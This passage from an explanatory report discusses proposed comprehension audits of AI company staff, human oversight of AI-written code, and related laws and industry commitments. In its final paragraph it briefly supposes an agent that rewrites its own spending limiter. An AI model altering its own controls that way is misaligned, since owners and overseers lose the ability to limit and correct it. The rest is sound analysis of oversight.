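A team that narrowly falls short gets a conditional pass and a deadline. A failure pauses every release that depends on the contribution, including releases for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the same restrictions apply until it does. After repeated failures, a unit loses its permission to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

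### Objections to comprehension audits

No company has tried such an audit yet. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot in which two outside auditors carry out 22 audits. It would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time (45 hours per audit) and 150 hours of the company's. They would count the pilot a success if, among other things, the auditors agreed on at least 90% of their grades before comparing notes. But they admit that if the auditors found no gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audit was too easy. One remedy would be to also test a few engineers who had not worked on the contribution, since the audit would be too easy if they passed too.

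Suitable auditors are scarce because they need to know as much as specialists in the field. The organisations that employ them also depend on AI companies for access, and sometimes for income, which could discourage them from failing a company. Bodkin and colleagues would limit the scheme to the leading companies for now, and would prefer a legal requirement under which companies can't choose their own auditors. This would help make auditors more independent but wouldn't increase the number of qualified people.

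Teams might also cram before the meeting. The short notice makes this harder, as do follow-up questions, which exposed the gap in the fictional case. Cramming is less harmful here than in most exams, because a team that crams ends up understanding its work better.

A more serious worry is scapegoating. Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they couldn't control. Bodkin and colleagues reply that the team is responsible as a group, and that a failure must not lead to discipline or count in anyone's performance review. This may be hard to maintain, because colleagues will remember if one engineer's answer delays a major release.

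### How much understanding is enough

The comprehension audit builds on a proposal in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* (Lin and colleagues, 2026). As Bodkin and colleagues describe it, human oversight declines as automation increases, and it stops being meaningful when people's understanding falls below what Lin and colleagues call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. Lin and colleagues propose testing people regularly without AI help and requiring their institution to act if their understanding falls below the threshold. Bodkin and colleagues say the proposal doesn't specify how to do this at an AI company, and they intend their audits to supply those details.

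A single threshold of understanding for all overseers would be hard to defend. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) argues that whether someone understands enough depends on the person, what they are trying to understand and why. The healthcare operator would fail a comprehension audit because she couldn't explain how her software works. Yet she prevented agents from reaching real data and decided what went live. For her purposes, knowing what each check covered and what its result could prove was more important than being able to explain the software. Someone who approves changes to how a company trains its next model needs to know much more, partly because some of the resulting faults may be undetectable and fixing others would mean training the model again.

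A better test for a lay overseer might be to have them predict what a change will do. Before the owner of the spending agent approves a new limiter, someone could ask the owner what it will do with a purchase of 10 when the agent has already spent 95 of 100, then run the limiter to check the answer. An owner who gets this wrong doesn't yet understand the change well enough to approve it.

### The case against reading every line

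Osmani used to advise programmers to review every line that AI wrote. In *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026), he says he now thinks they don't need to, although every change still needs some review and a person who answers for the decision to release it. He expects every industry to stop reading most of its code once it has another good reason to trust that code. He thinks the timing depends on how hard it is to check unread code and to undo failures that the checks miss. Osmani says he isn't neutral, because he helps build a tool that writes code.

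His best evidence is that careful reading misses a lot. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and estimated that automatic AI review of every change would have caught about a third of them in advance. The company's existing checks, which included people, had missed these bugs, but the AI reviewer would also have missed about two-thirds of them. Anthropic's engineers mark less than 1% of the AI reviewer's findings as wrong, so it rarely raises false alarms, but that figure doesn't measure how much it misses.

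Osmani also cites a 2013 study at Microsoft, where only 14% of 570 review comments were about defects. Much of the rest shared knowledge or suggested better approaches. He concludes that machine review is a weaker answer than it sounds. Bodkin and colleagues would agree, because an AI reviewer can find a bug without any person learning how the code works.

Osmani's two criteria, how hard a change is to check and how hard it is to undo, are a sensible guide to where people should spend their time. If an agent changes the colour of a button, anyone can check it at a glance and undo it easily, so nobody needs to read the code. The limiter is also easy to check because it is only one line long, but if it is wrong, the owner may not be able to get the money back, so somebody competent should read it. Lay overseers will find it hard to tell which changes are like the button and which are like the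 limiter. Osmani leaves that judgement to the person who approves the change, and the healthcare operator's experience suggests that people judge this worst where they can't see the result.

### What companies and the law require

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to host independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and Anthropic wants governments to make this compulsory. That access would let evaluators carry out comprehension audits, but according to Bodkin and colleagues, neither promise includes testing what staff understand. Both companies are also certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Certification involves checking that management processes exist, but not whether staff understand the systems.

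On 29 September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these is an examination of the staff.

Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in 2026, and a similar New York law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bodkin and colleagues say both laws are making AI companies adopt more formal procedures. But they know of no published scheme for advanced AI under which developers must show that the people responsible understand what they are building before work can continue.

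The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring that overseers understand the systems they oversee. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do. It doesn't specify how well they must understand this, or require companies to test whether they do. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the EU has delayed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

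Even then, the rules will not cover every agent. A system counts as high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or if its purpose falls within one of eight areas, such as education or the justice system. An agent that does its owner's shopping would probably not qualify. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act is based on the assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. An agent that rewrites its own spending limiter can change those risks suddenly.
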